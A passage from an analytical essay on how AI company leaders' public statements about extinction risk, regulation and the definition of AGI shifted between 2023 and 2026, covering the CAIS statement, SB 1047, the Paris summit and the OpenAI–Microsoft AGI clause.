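
On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. The signatories agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they placed it "alongside" other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

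"Mitigating" a risk only means reducing it. Someone who believes the risk is 10% and helps bring it down to 9% has mitigated it. The word sets no limit on acceptable risk, whereas the pause letter's standard was safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

"The risk of extinction" is the strongest phrase in the statement. A signatory accepts that the risk exists and that the harm is the death of everyone, which Altman had avoided saying two weeks earlier. The phrase doesn't specify a probability, so someone who puts it at 50% and someone who puts it at one in a thousand can both sign in good faith. With about eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance is an expected loss of eight million lives. "From AI" is just as broad, since it covers both misuse and loss of control.

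The phrase "should be a global priority" leaves open whose priority it is. "Global" suggests governments acting together, so a chief executive can sign the statement and still regard the work as mainly the job of governments. Calling it "a" priority also leaves room for others to rank higher.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war can be read strictly or loosely. Governments do not let private companies build nuclear weapons, so on the strict reading the heads of AI companies were asking for very tight state control over themselves. On the looser reading, "alongside" only means that AI belongs on a list of serious problems. A company head can then call preventing extinction a priority and continue to build AI, just as nuclear-armed states say they want to prevent nuclear war while keeping their arsenals. The comparison may also understate the danger, since a pandemic or a nuclear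 war would probably leave survivors.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* contains no cause, probability, date, remedy or duty to slow down. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that this was deliberate because a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. One stated aim was to create common knowledge, so that experts who took the danger seriously would know how many others did too.

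Brevity was the right choice for that purpose because it let people who disagreed about licenses and pauses sign together. Afterwards, it was much harder to dismiss the worry as a fringe belief. But the statement contained no promise that signatories could be held to, so a company could start training a larger model the next morning without contradicting it.

### Who signed and who did not

More than 350 people signed the statement at first. Besides Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the signatories included Legg; Suleyman, who by then ran the startup Inflection AI; and Mostaque, who had also signed the pause letter. Sutskever and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, also listed Kevin Scott,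 Microsoft's chief technology officer, among the signatories.

The third winner of that award, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed by the day of publication. The Center for AI Safety displays the names of signatories who were senior executives of Microsoft and Google, but not those of the companies' chief executives, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai.

Musk's name is also missing from the signatories that the Center for AI Safety displays. That is odd after nine years of warnings, since he had nothing to lose by signing. He had backed the letter that would have stopped his rivals. Altman rejected that letter but signed the extinction statement, which stopped nobody. Both choices match the men's business interests, but it would be a mistake to infer much about belief from either, since Musk's record shows that a leader can fear extinction and not sign.

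### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Three weeks after the statement, Perrigo (2023) published documents about the draft AI Act, the European Union's broad law on AI, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. TIME had obtained the documents from the European Commission.

OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a label that brought duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September the company argued in a seven-page paper sent to officials that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could put it to high-risk uses. It asked them to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work, and to rely on labeling instead. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in schools and hiring, and the freedom to update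 a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment.

The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not contain the disputed amendment. It gave "foundation models", the large systems underlying products like ChatGPT, a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so it is uncertain how much OpenAI's lobbying contributed.

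An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had written the paper at policymakers' request, that the draft AI Act had changed a great deal since, and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The timing is somewhat favorable to OpenAI, which sent the paper before it had released ChatGPT or GPT-4 and eight months before Altman asked senators to require licenses. The company's requests also fit its position in the May 2023 post that existing systems need only ordinary rules.

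They fit less well with Altman's conduct that month. Days after offering the Senate an agency that could shut his company down, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat. The European duties were far milder than a revocable license, but they were in a bill close to passing, while the American license was only an idea. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures and then refused when someone proposed making them the legal minimum. That is the most damaging point in the article, because a company that already takes such precautions should find it easy to accept them as law.

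### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July and grouped AI's risks by how soon he expected them. He described bias and misinformation as short-term risks and said large-scale misuse of AI, above all in biology, was two to three years away. He placed existential risk in the long term, calling it "at least potentially real" but too abstract to legislate on directly, and said lawmakers should work on nearer dangers as practice. Like Altman, he steered the senators away from extinction, but he did so openly and explained his reasons.

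His forecast was based on six months of research by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. They had studied steps in making biological weapons that require expertise not found in textbooks or on Google. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all of them unless developers and governments added safeguards. He kept the findings vague and offered senators a private briefing. That was responsible, since the details could help an attacker, but it meant the public could not check the evidence.

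Amodei based the extrapolation on three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. The low figures multiply to 2 × √2 × 2, or about 5.7-fold growth a year, and the high figures to 5 × 2 × 2, or 20-fold. That is a 32-fold increase over two years at the low rate, and an 8,000-fold increase over three years at the high rate. He called the extrapolation "straightforward", but these totals differ by a factor of 250, and he did not explain how much growth a model would need to master the missing steps.

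His forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. He predicted what models would be able to do if safeguards were missing, so the relevant test is what a model can do with its safeguards removed, and an absence of attacks would not refute him. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people trying to make such weapons. This suggests he was roughly right about the direction and timing. It does not show that a model could supply every missing step, and the judgment came from his own company.

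Amodei recommended that new models pass rigorous safety tests, both during training and before release. He acknowledged in writing that such tests could cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development, and that this may be a necessary outcome". Neither the extinction statement nor Altman's testimony had said that a slowdown might be necessary. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces the opening remarks Amodei read aloud, which do not mention the possible slowdown. They also omit the condition about safeguards, so senators who only listened heard a starker forecast than the one he had submitted.

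## Benefits and competition with China take the foreground, 2024–2025

Fifteen months after Amodei told senators that safety testing might have to slow AI development, he published a long essay on how AI could end most disease. Altman had posted his own account of coming prosperity less than three weeks earlier. Altman wrote another in June 2025, and Zuckerberg published one that July. Over the same period, the companies talked to governments less about controlling dangerous models and more about staying ahead of China.

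### Four essays on what AI could bring

In "The Intelligence Age", from September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, calculated that 3,000 days would end in December 2032, but noted that the phrase could cover anything short of 10,000 days, which would end in 2052. Altman attributed AI progress to deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data. He wrote that it had worked and that it got predictably better as developers added computing power and data.

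Altman concluded that the world needed far more chips and energy. Without them, he wrote, AI would be a scarce resource that "wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for rich people. He therefore stressed the danger of having too little AI. He accepted that there would be downsides, but his example was change in the labor market, and he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". That example fit Blumenthal's suggestion at the 2023 hearing that Altman's old warning about humanity's existence might really have been about jobs.

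"The Gentle Singularity" states dates more confidently. Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, robots doing real-world tasks perhaps in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He described several self-reinforcing processes: AI helps researchers build better AI, revenue pays for more data centers, and robots may eventually build more robots. He called the first "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

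Less than a tenth of the essay's roughly 1,700 words are about danger. Altman warned that a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use a system. He proposed a two-step plan: solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His example of a misaligned system was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling. He did not mention weapons, extinction or loss of control.

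In 2015 Altman had said that people might not notice and correct a dangerous system in time because software could improve itself. In 2025 he still expected self-improvement but thought people would adapt, arguing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". An exponential curve does look like this from every point, because it grows by the same factor each year, but that factor may still be too large for institutions to cope with. Altman imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a month. At that pace, a legislature that took a year to respond to a problem would be 120 years of research behind. People get used to new products quickly, but that is little evidence that they could fix a faulty system at such a speed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thanked Altman for publishing his thinking, complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*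 that he was reassuring readers when the default outcome was "for everything to be not fine".

Amodei's essay is several times longer and argues much more carefully. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, avoided the term AGI and wrote of "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, and its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026. Most of his forecasts concern the five to ten years after that:

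- **Health:** 50 to 100 years of biological progress, with prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, at least 95% less cancer, and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan to 150.
- **Mental health:** cures for most mental illness.
- **Poverty:** as a "dream scenario", economic growth of 20% a year in developing countries.

He based the health forecast on how much extra intelligence would help when other things also limit progress. Experiments take time, data may be missing, and laws and human habits get in the way. But he argued that about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. He therefore guessed that AI could make them at least ten times as often. Ten times the normal rate for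 five to ten years gives his 50 to 100 years of progress. He did not expect a hundredfold increase, because some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones.

That last limit may matter more than Amodei allowed. If each discovery in a chain needs two years of experiments, only five can be made in ten years, however many geniuses are available. Amodei thought most discoveries were independent, so researchers could pursue hundreds at once, but he was relying mainly on his own experience as a biologist.

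His economic scenario is also optimistic even at the growth rate he assumes. He wrote that 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000, to China's present level in five to ten years. Ignoring population growth, output per person would reach about $12,400 after ten years, which is close to China's level, but only about $5,000 after five.

Amodei deliberately left out most dangers because he was describing what happens "if everything goes right". He mentioned the possibility of an unaligned AI only in a parenthesis and wrote at more length about two other problems. He saw no strong reason to believe AI would favor democracy and peace, because it could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance. He also thought the present economic system would eventually stop making sense once AI could do nearly all work cheaply.

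In *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta letter of about 550 words dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He did not explain how self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, and focused more on who would benefit. He wrote that other companies wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output", while Meta would give everyone a personal assistant, reached through devices such as glasses.

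Zuckerberg devoted two sentences, about 30 words in all, to danger. He wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be rigorous about mitigating them and careful about what it chose to open source. Nolan (2025) treated the caution about open source as a shift. It was a significant one, because a year earlier Zuckerberg had published a manifesto for releasing models openly. A company can't take an openly released model back from someone who misuses it. But withholding the best models also suits a company that wants to sell access to them, and Zuckerberg did not say which risks he had in mind.

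Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg all expected AI to help build better AI, the process behind many predictions that humans will lose control of it. Only Amodei gave a reason why this process might not speed up uncontrollably, writing in a footnote that physical and social constraints would limit its effects. Altman and Zuckerberg presented it as a sign that benefits were near.

### Amodei's case for hope and Tegmark's reply

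Amodei explained why he had said so little about AI's benefits. He wrote that market forces would deliver many of them anyway, whereas human choices could greatly change the risks. He also thought that a company head who praises AI can sound like a propagandist, and that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book". He disliked leaders who talk like prophets and visions that read like science fiction.

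He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people needed something to fight for. "Fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough," he wrote. He saw the risks as the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future, so his hope for that future gave him more reason to take them seriously.

The same hope can also be a reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that Amodei expected AI to cure, so each year of delay could mean tens of millions of deaths. But there are eight billion people alive. Even if a one-year delay led to all 60 million deaths, it would save lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, without counting future generations. In 2023 Amodei had put the risk of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Not all of that was extinction, but someone who believes anything like those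 numbers should be willing to wait a good while for a modest gain in safety, so the benefits he described do not by themselves justify speed.

His argument about geopolitics comes closer to doing so. He proposed what he called an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and blocking its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its adversaries would be better off accepting the same offer than competing.

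Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, called this a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that both sides would lose a race to AGI if either one finished, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. His reason was that developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He wrote that if the West pursued the entente, China would almost certainly race as well, and both would cut corners. He proposed that countries develop controllable AI for particular purposes under binding safety standards, and keep AGI off the market until its developers could give quantitative guarantees that it was safe. He expected the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they had for drugs and aircraft.

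Tegmark's argument rests mainly on the premise that developers will not be able to control AGI by the time they build it. If they can, the race has a winner. A commenter on his post raised the other important disagreement, whether people should fear losing control of AI more than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose racing raises the chance of losing control by *x* and lowers the chance of permanent authoritarian rule by *y*. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing makes sense only if *y* is larger than *x*. Amodei gave no estimate of either, although his strategy depends on the comparison. Tegmark's plan also has a weakness, because a government that doubts the danger has no selfish reason to hold AGI back.

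### Altman's democratic and authoritarian futures

Altman had made a similar argument before any of the four essays appeared. In "Who will control the future of AI?", published in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024, he wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI and its benefits or authoritarian governments would use it to cement their power, with "no third option".

He wanted the United States to protect its companies' models from theft, build more data centers and power plants, settle its rules on exports and foreign investment in AI, and help create global norms for the technology. The day before publication, he told Axios (2024) that Washington was not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants". He also wanted state governments to do more to help with data centers, power, water and manufacturing.

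Altman had spent years describing a third possibility, an AI system that nobody controls, which would be neither democratic nor authoritarian. His 2015 posts were about this outcome, which could result from a program run by either side. By leaving it out, he shifted the question from whether anyone can control superintelligence to which country should.

The essay still showed some of his earlier concern for safety. He wanted global norms to focus on it and thought the United States would have to keep talking with China. He mentioned his old proposal for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but called it "just one potential model". Another was ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, which has no inspectors and no power to stop anyone from building something dangerous. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), the Center for AI Policy,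 an advocacy group, welcomed his points on cybersecurity and export controls but thought he had fallen short on safety and wanted decisive action from Congress.

### California's SB 1047

The companies' reactions to a bill then before California's legislature would show which rules they could accept. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have to write plans for preventing catastrophes, submit them to the state attorney general and be able to shut down the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could hold them liable for serious harm. The bill would also protect whistleblowers and require developers to report safety incidents (Fortune, 2024). It was much less strict than what Altman had proposed to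 the U.S. Senate a year earlier, because it did not require developers to get a license.

OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that rules for frontier models belonged at the federal level because biological and other weapons were matters of national security (OpenAI, 2024). He said that federal agencies had the experts, and that competing with them for staff would spread scarce talent thinly. He also wrote that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China, and that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

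The point about expertise is good, but the one about departures is weak because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety plans and the attorney general's role only to say that federal officials should handle such things.

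Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on the same day and reached a different conclusion. Anthropic (2024) had earlier offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it, and they had since accepted about half of the company's suggestions. Amodei now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He agreed with OpenAI that federal rules might be best in theory, but he thought AI could allow serious misuse in cyberattacks and biology in as little as one to three years, and that Congress would not act in time. OpenAI was asking California to wait for a federal law that nobody was close to passing, and anyone who takes Amodei's dates seriously would consider that wait too risky.

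Amodei also pointed out that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety plans or test results. He thought that requiring companies to have a plan and be honest about it had very little downside. SB 53, which California passed the following year, is close to this part of the bill.

Anthropic had made its support conditional on changes to the bill. In its earlier letter, it asked legislators to remove broad "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state penalize a company before anything went wrong. It preferred to let companies design their own plans and hold them liable if a catastrophe followed. Amodei argued that the science was too young for detailed rules. But liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay damages greater than its worth and nobody can sue after an extinction. The amended bill still let the attorney general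 ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred, and Amodei listed this among his remaining worries.

Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern about SB 1047, and Meta argued that the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that the two companies together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying California officials about the bill and dozens of other policies.

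Musk supported the bill, writing on X on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it because of the risk to the public. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) questioned his motives, since he had called for a pause in 2023 while pursuing his own AI projects. But the bill would have applied to xAI as it trained larger models, while the pause would have held back only his rivals, so his post is better evidence of sincerity than his signature on the pause letter.

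Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security", because it covered only large, expensive models and smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### The Paris summit

Governments met in Paris in February 2025 for an AI summit that focused almost exclusively on innovation and competition, according to *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. The first summit in the series, held in England in 2023, had focused on safety.

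US Vice President JD Vance said in a speech that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the *Spectator*'s transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described this warning as a rebuke to Europe and a sign of a three-way rift between the US, Europe and China. Vance added that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would serve the public or the company. A chief executive who repeated Altman's 2023 request for licenses would now have met open suspicion from the White House.

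Pichai told the summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. On a podcast later that year, he called the underlying risk high. These opinions are compatible, since a technology can be both dangerous and too valuable to forgo. But he gave the reassuring one to heads of government, who could have acted on a warning about the danger.

Amodei publicly called the summit a "missed opportunity," Euronews reported, and said the next one should center on keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and fast-approaching economic changes. Even in this criticism, he put democratic leadership alongside safety. In the full statement, Anthropic warned that AI might bring the largest change to the global labor market in history and urged governments to measure its effects. Among other critics, an expert named Leslie told Euronews that the summit had neglected unequal access to computing power,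 especially in the Global South.

### From licenses to a light touch

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It asked the federal government to override state AI laws and instead offer developers a voluntary partnership with federal experts on testing and security. It also asked for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material, help with infrastructure, and export policies that would spread American AI abroad. It justified much of this by the need to beat China, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest model had shown that the American lead was narrowing.

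Seven months earlier, OpenAI had opposed California's bill, arguing that the rules should be federal. It now proposed removing the state rules and making the federal ones voluntary, which would have left developers with no binding rules on catastrophic risk at either level.

Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, had called the hearing to discuss how the United States could win the AI race.

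| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval of powerful models | A new agency should license them, and be able to take the license away | Requiring approval would be "disastrous" for US leadership |
| Safety standards | The agency should set them, including tests a model must pass before release | Government standards could be helpful but are not necessary |
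| Checks by outsiders | Independent experts should audit models | Not part of his answer on approval |
| Other countries | Partners in setting international standards | Chiefly rivals, with China not far behind |
| Harm he warned of | The industry could "cause significant harm to the world" | Regulation could go too far, with very bad consequences |

The two sets of answers are not perfectly comparable because the senators asked different questions. In 2023 Senator Kennedy asked for a plan on the assumption that someone might use AI to kill everyone. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval, which invited the answer he got. But the European law does not require companies to get a government license before they release a chatbot. Altman himself had made the stricter proposal of licensing, and he did not mention that he once thought it necessary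 or explain what had changed. He did tell Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that some policy was good, but he wanted a single, light federal framework instead of 50 different sets of state rules.

### Why Amodei's message changed less

Amodei spoke about China at least as often as Altman did, but he used the rivalry to argue for tighter US controls on exports of advanced chips. He made this case in an essay published in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Anthropic repeated the request in its own submission to the White House that March, and also asked the government to expand its ability to test models for national security risks. In June, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Amodei opposed the ban in a newspaper article and proposed a federal requirement to disclose safety practices.

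Chip controls fit his warnings better than "scaling quickly" does. A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down, and only speeding up shortens the time available for safety work. If controls left China two years behind, American companies could spend one of those years on safety and still finish first, but in 2025 no law or agreement required them to. Controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips and little reason to trust an American offer of cooperation. Anthropic benefits from the controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors, but OpenAI and Google benefit in the same way.

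### Explaining the change

The new administration only partly explains the shift. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI the day he took office in January 2025, and companies had obvious reasons to adopt his priorities. But Altman's newspaper essay, OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 and "The Intelligence Age" all came before the election. OpenAI went further after the election. In August 2024 Kwon had praised Biden's order and several safety bills in Congress. By March 2025 the company was asking for voluntary arrangements, and in May Altman called prior approval disastrous.

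The need to raise money fits the early dates better. OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion when Altman posted "The Intelligence Age", and Siegler listed this among the possible reasons for the timing, though he thought a coming United Nations meeting more likely. The need for capital then grew. In February 2025 Altman posted three observations on the economics of AI. The first was that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. The second was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, which makes existing capabilities more affordable. But paying for larger systems makes sense only if the value of intelligence rises faster than the resources it requires. Altman's third observation was that it does, and he offered no data for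 it. Investors had to believe in the benefits, and in September he called more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue".

However, commercial pressure does not force a leader to stop warning about catastrophe. Anthropic also needed billions of dollars, and Amodei kept warning. Anthropic sold mostly to businesses, which may value a reputation for caution, while OpenAI had a mass-market product and a much larger construction program that needed government help.

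Altman may also have changed his mind. He told Schatz that as he learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. Many people come to that view after dealing with governments, and DeepSeek gave him a new reason to doubt the secure American lead he had assumed in 2015. But DeepSeek's breakthrough came months after OpenAI opposed SB 1047. A fear of bad regulation is also a reason to propose better rules, or to explain why a license for only the most capable models would fail, and he did neither at the hearing.

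Better evidence about the risks could justify a calmer tone about some of them. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people had used models at least as capable as GPT-4 without a catastrophe, which made existing products look safer than some critics had feared. This revealed much less about the future systems Altman had wanted to license. Evidence about biological weapons suggested that the risk was growing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections two weeks after Altman's testimony, and in June OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach a high level of biological capability.

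## OpenAI, Microsoft and the changing definition of AGI

Many of the promises and forecasts that company leaders make depend on when AGI arrives, yet the leaders rarely agree on what would count as AGI. This disagreement usually costs nobody any money, but it could have cost billions of dollars under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest corporate backer.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones, and "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. The definition also doesn't exclude physical work, so a system that writes superbly but can't repair a pipe might not qualify. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as doing most valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. That is a much easier test, because it leaves out manual work and only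 requires a system to match people.

### The clause in the contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Their contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the contract defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's Charter. Microsoft's license covered only technology short of AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived, according to the company's description of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024).

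The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under a nonprofit's control instead of handing them to a company that answers to shareholders. DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained something similar from Google, but OpenAI described its arrangement in public. The clause also gave OpenAI leverage, because declaring AGI would cut off its main investor. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Futurism, some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but the company was so far behind in AI that it signed anyway.

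A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave investors. According to those documents, AGI would be achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Futurism instead describes this as "sufficient AGI", a separate milestone that OpenAI could also declare.

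Profit is a bad measure of intelligence, because a dull product with no competitors could pass the test while a brilliant system that its developer gave away might never pass. The threshold may also have been rising. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft was targeting a $92 billion return on about $13 billion, according to documents shown at the trial. GeekWire described a footnote under which that return would rise by 20% a year from 2025, roughly doubling in four years. If the profit test was tied to what investors were owed, the profit required for AGI was also rising by 20% a year, whatever the models could do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029.

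By mid-2025 the two companies openly disagreed about AGI. OODA Loop summarized a press report that Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. OpenAI's executives had reportedly discussed basing a declaration on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is a small share of the world's valuable work, so such an agent would not have met the Charter's definition. Each side's opinion matched its financial interest, so both opinions are weak evidence about the science.

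### An expert panel, then no clause

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its exclusive rights would still end with AGI, as would its share of OpenAI's revenue. Its access to confidential research methods would end with AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

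That left OpenAI with a financial reason to declare AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the revenue share as 20%, and GeekWire put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion. If the share applied to all of that revenue, a verified declaration would have been worth about $4 billion a year, and more as revenue grew. The public could not judge how hard verification would be because the companies, as The Decoder complained, had named no panel members and published no criteria.

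In a joint statement published on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They then amended the contract again. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took that phrase to mean the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

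GeekWire relayed a report that the cap is $38 billion, which a 20% share would reach after $190 billion of revenue. The agreement now uses dates and a sum of money, both of which can be checked, instead of AGI.

### How Altman's wording changed

Altman used the word in several ways over the same period:

- **Until 2024:** AGI is OpenAI's mission, as the Charter defines it.
- **January 2025:** He writes that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and is turning to superintelligence, according to TIME. Two weeks later, with rumors spreading that OpenAI had already succeeded, he denies having built AGI and tells followers to cut their expectations "100x" (Fortune (2025)).
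- **February 2025:** In a footnote to *Three Observations*, he explains that his use of "AGI" is not meant to alter the definitions in the Microsoft contract.
- **August 2025:** He calls AGI "not a super useful term" because companies and individuals define it differently, in an interview reproduced by Newsio (2025).
- **Late 2025:** He says on a podcast that "we never defined that" and suggests AGI may already have come and gone, Windows Central reported.
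- **July 2026:** He announces that the singularity, the point at which AI progress outruns people's ability to follow it, has arrived (ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026)).

Taken literally, the podcast remark is wrong, because OpenAI had defined AGI in its Charter and in a contract. Altman may have meant that no definition was precise enough to settle an argument, which is true. But in January he had treated the traditional understanding of AGI as clear enough to be confident about meeting it.

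### One system under seven definitions

Amodei's "powerful AI", with its Nobel Prize standard, is among the stricter definitions. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, published a more measurable one, a scale called "Levels of AGI" that rates a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it covers. A general system is "Emerging" if it roughly equals an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches the median skilled adult, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. The researchers rated the ChatGPT of that time as Emerging. Rating performance and range separately avoids a common confusion, because a system can be superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out about a pocket calculator in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

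In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed watching for 10% growth in the world economy instead. A company would find that growth very hard to fake, but it is a poor warning sign of danger, because a system could help someone build a biological weapon without adding to economic growth.

A hypothetical system can do 80% of office tasks better than a typical skilled employee. It works alone for a day at a time, cannot do physical work and has earned its developer $5 billion in total. If office work makes up 60% of the value of all paid work, the system can do 48% of paid work by value (0.8 × 60%), just short of "most". If office work makes up 65%, the system can do 52%.

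| Definition | Is the system AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter and the 2019 contract | Unclear | It depends on how much of all valuable work is office work, and on whether a day alone is "highly autonomous" |
| The reported $100 billion profit test | Probably not | It has earned a twentieth of the sum, though OpenAI could argue that it is able to earn the rest |
| The expert panel of October 2025 | Unknown | The companies published no criteria |
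| A definition Altman mentioned in August 2025, doing "a significant amount of the work in the world" | Yes | About half of all paid work is significant |
| DeepMind's levels | Probably, at the Competent level | It beats the typical skilled adult at most office tasks, but it must also be able to learn new ones |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | No | It outdoes typical employees, not Nobel Prize winners |
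| Nadella's growth test | Not yet | World economic growth is far below 10% |

All seven verdicts are about the same machine, so a listener learns very little about it from hearing that it is or isn't AGI.

### Useful vagueness

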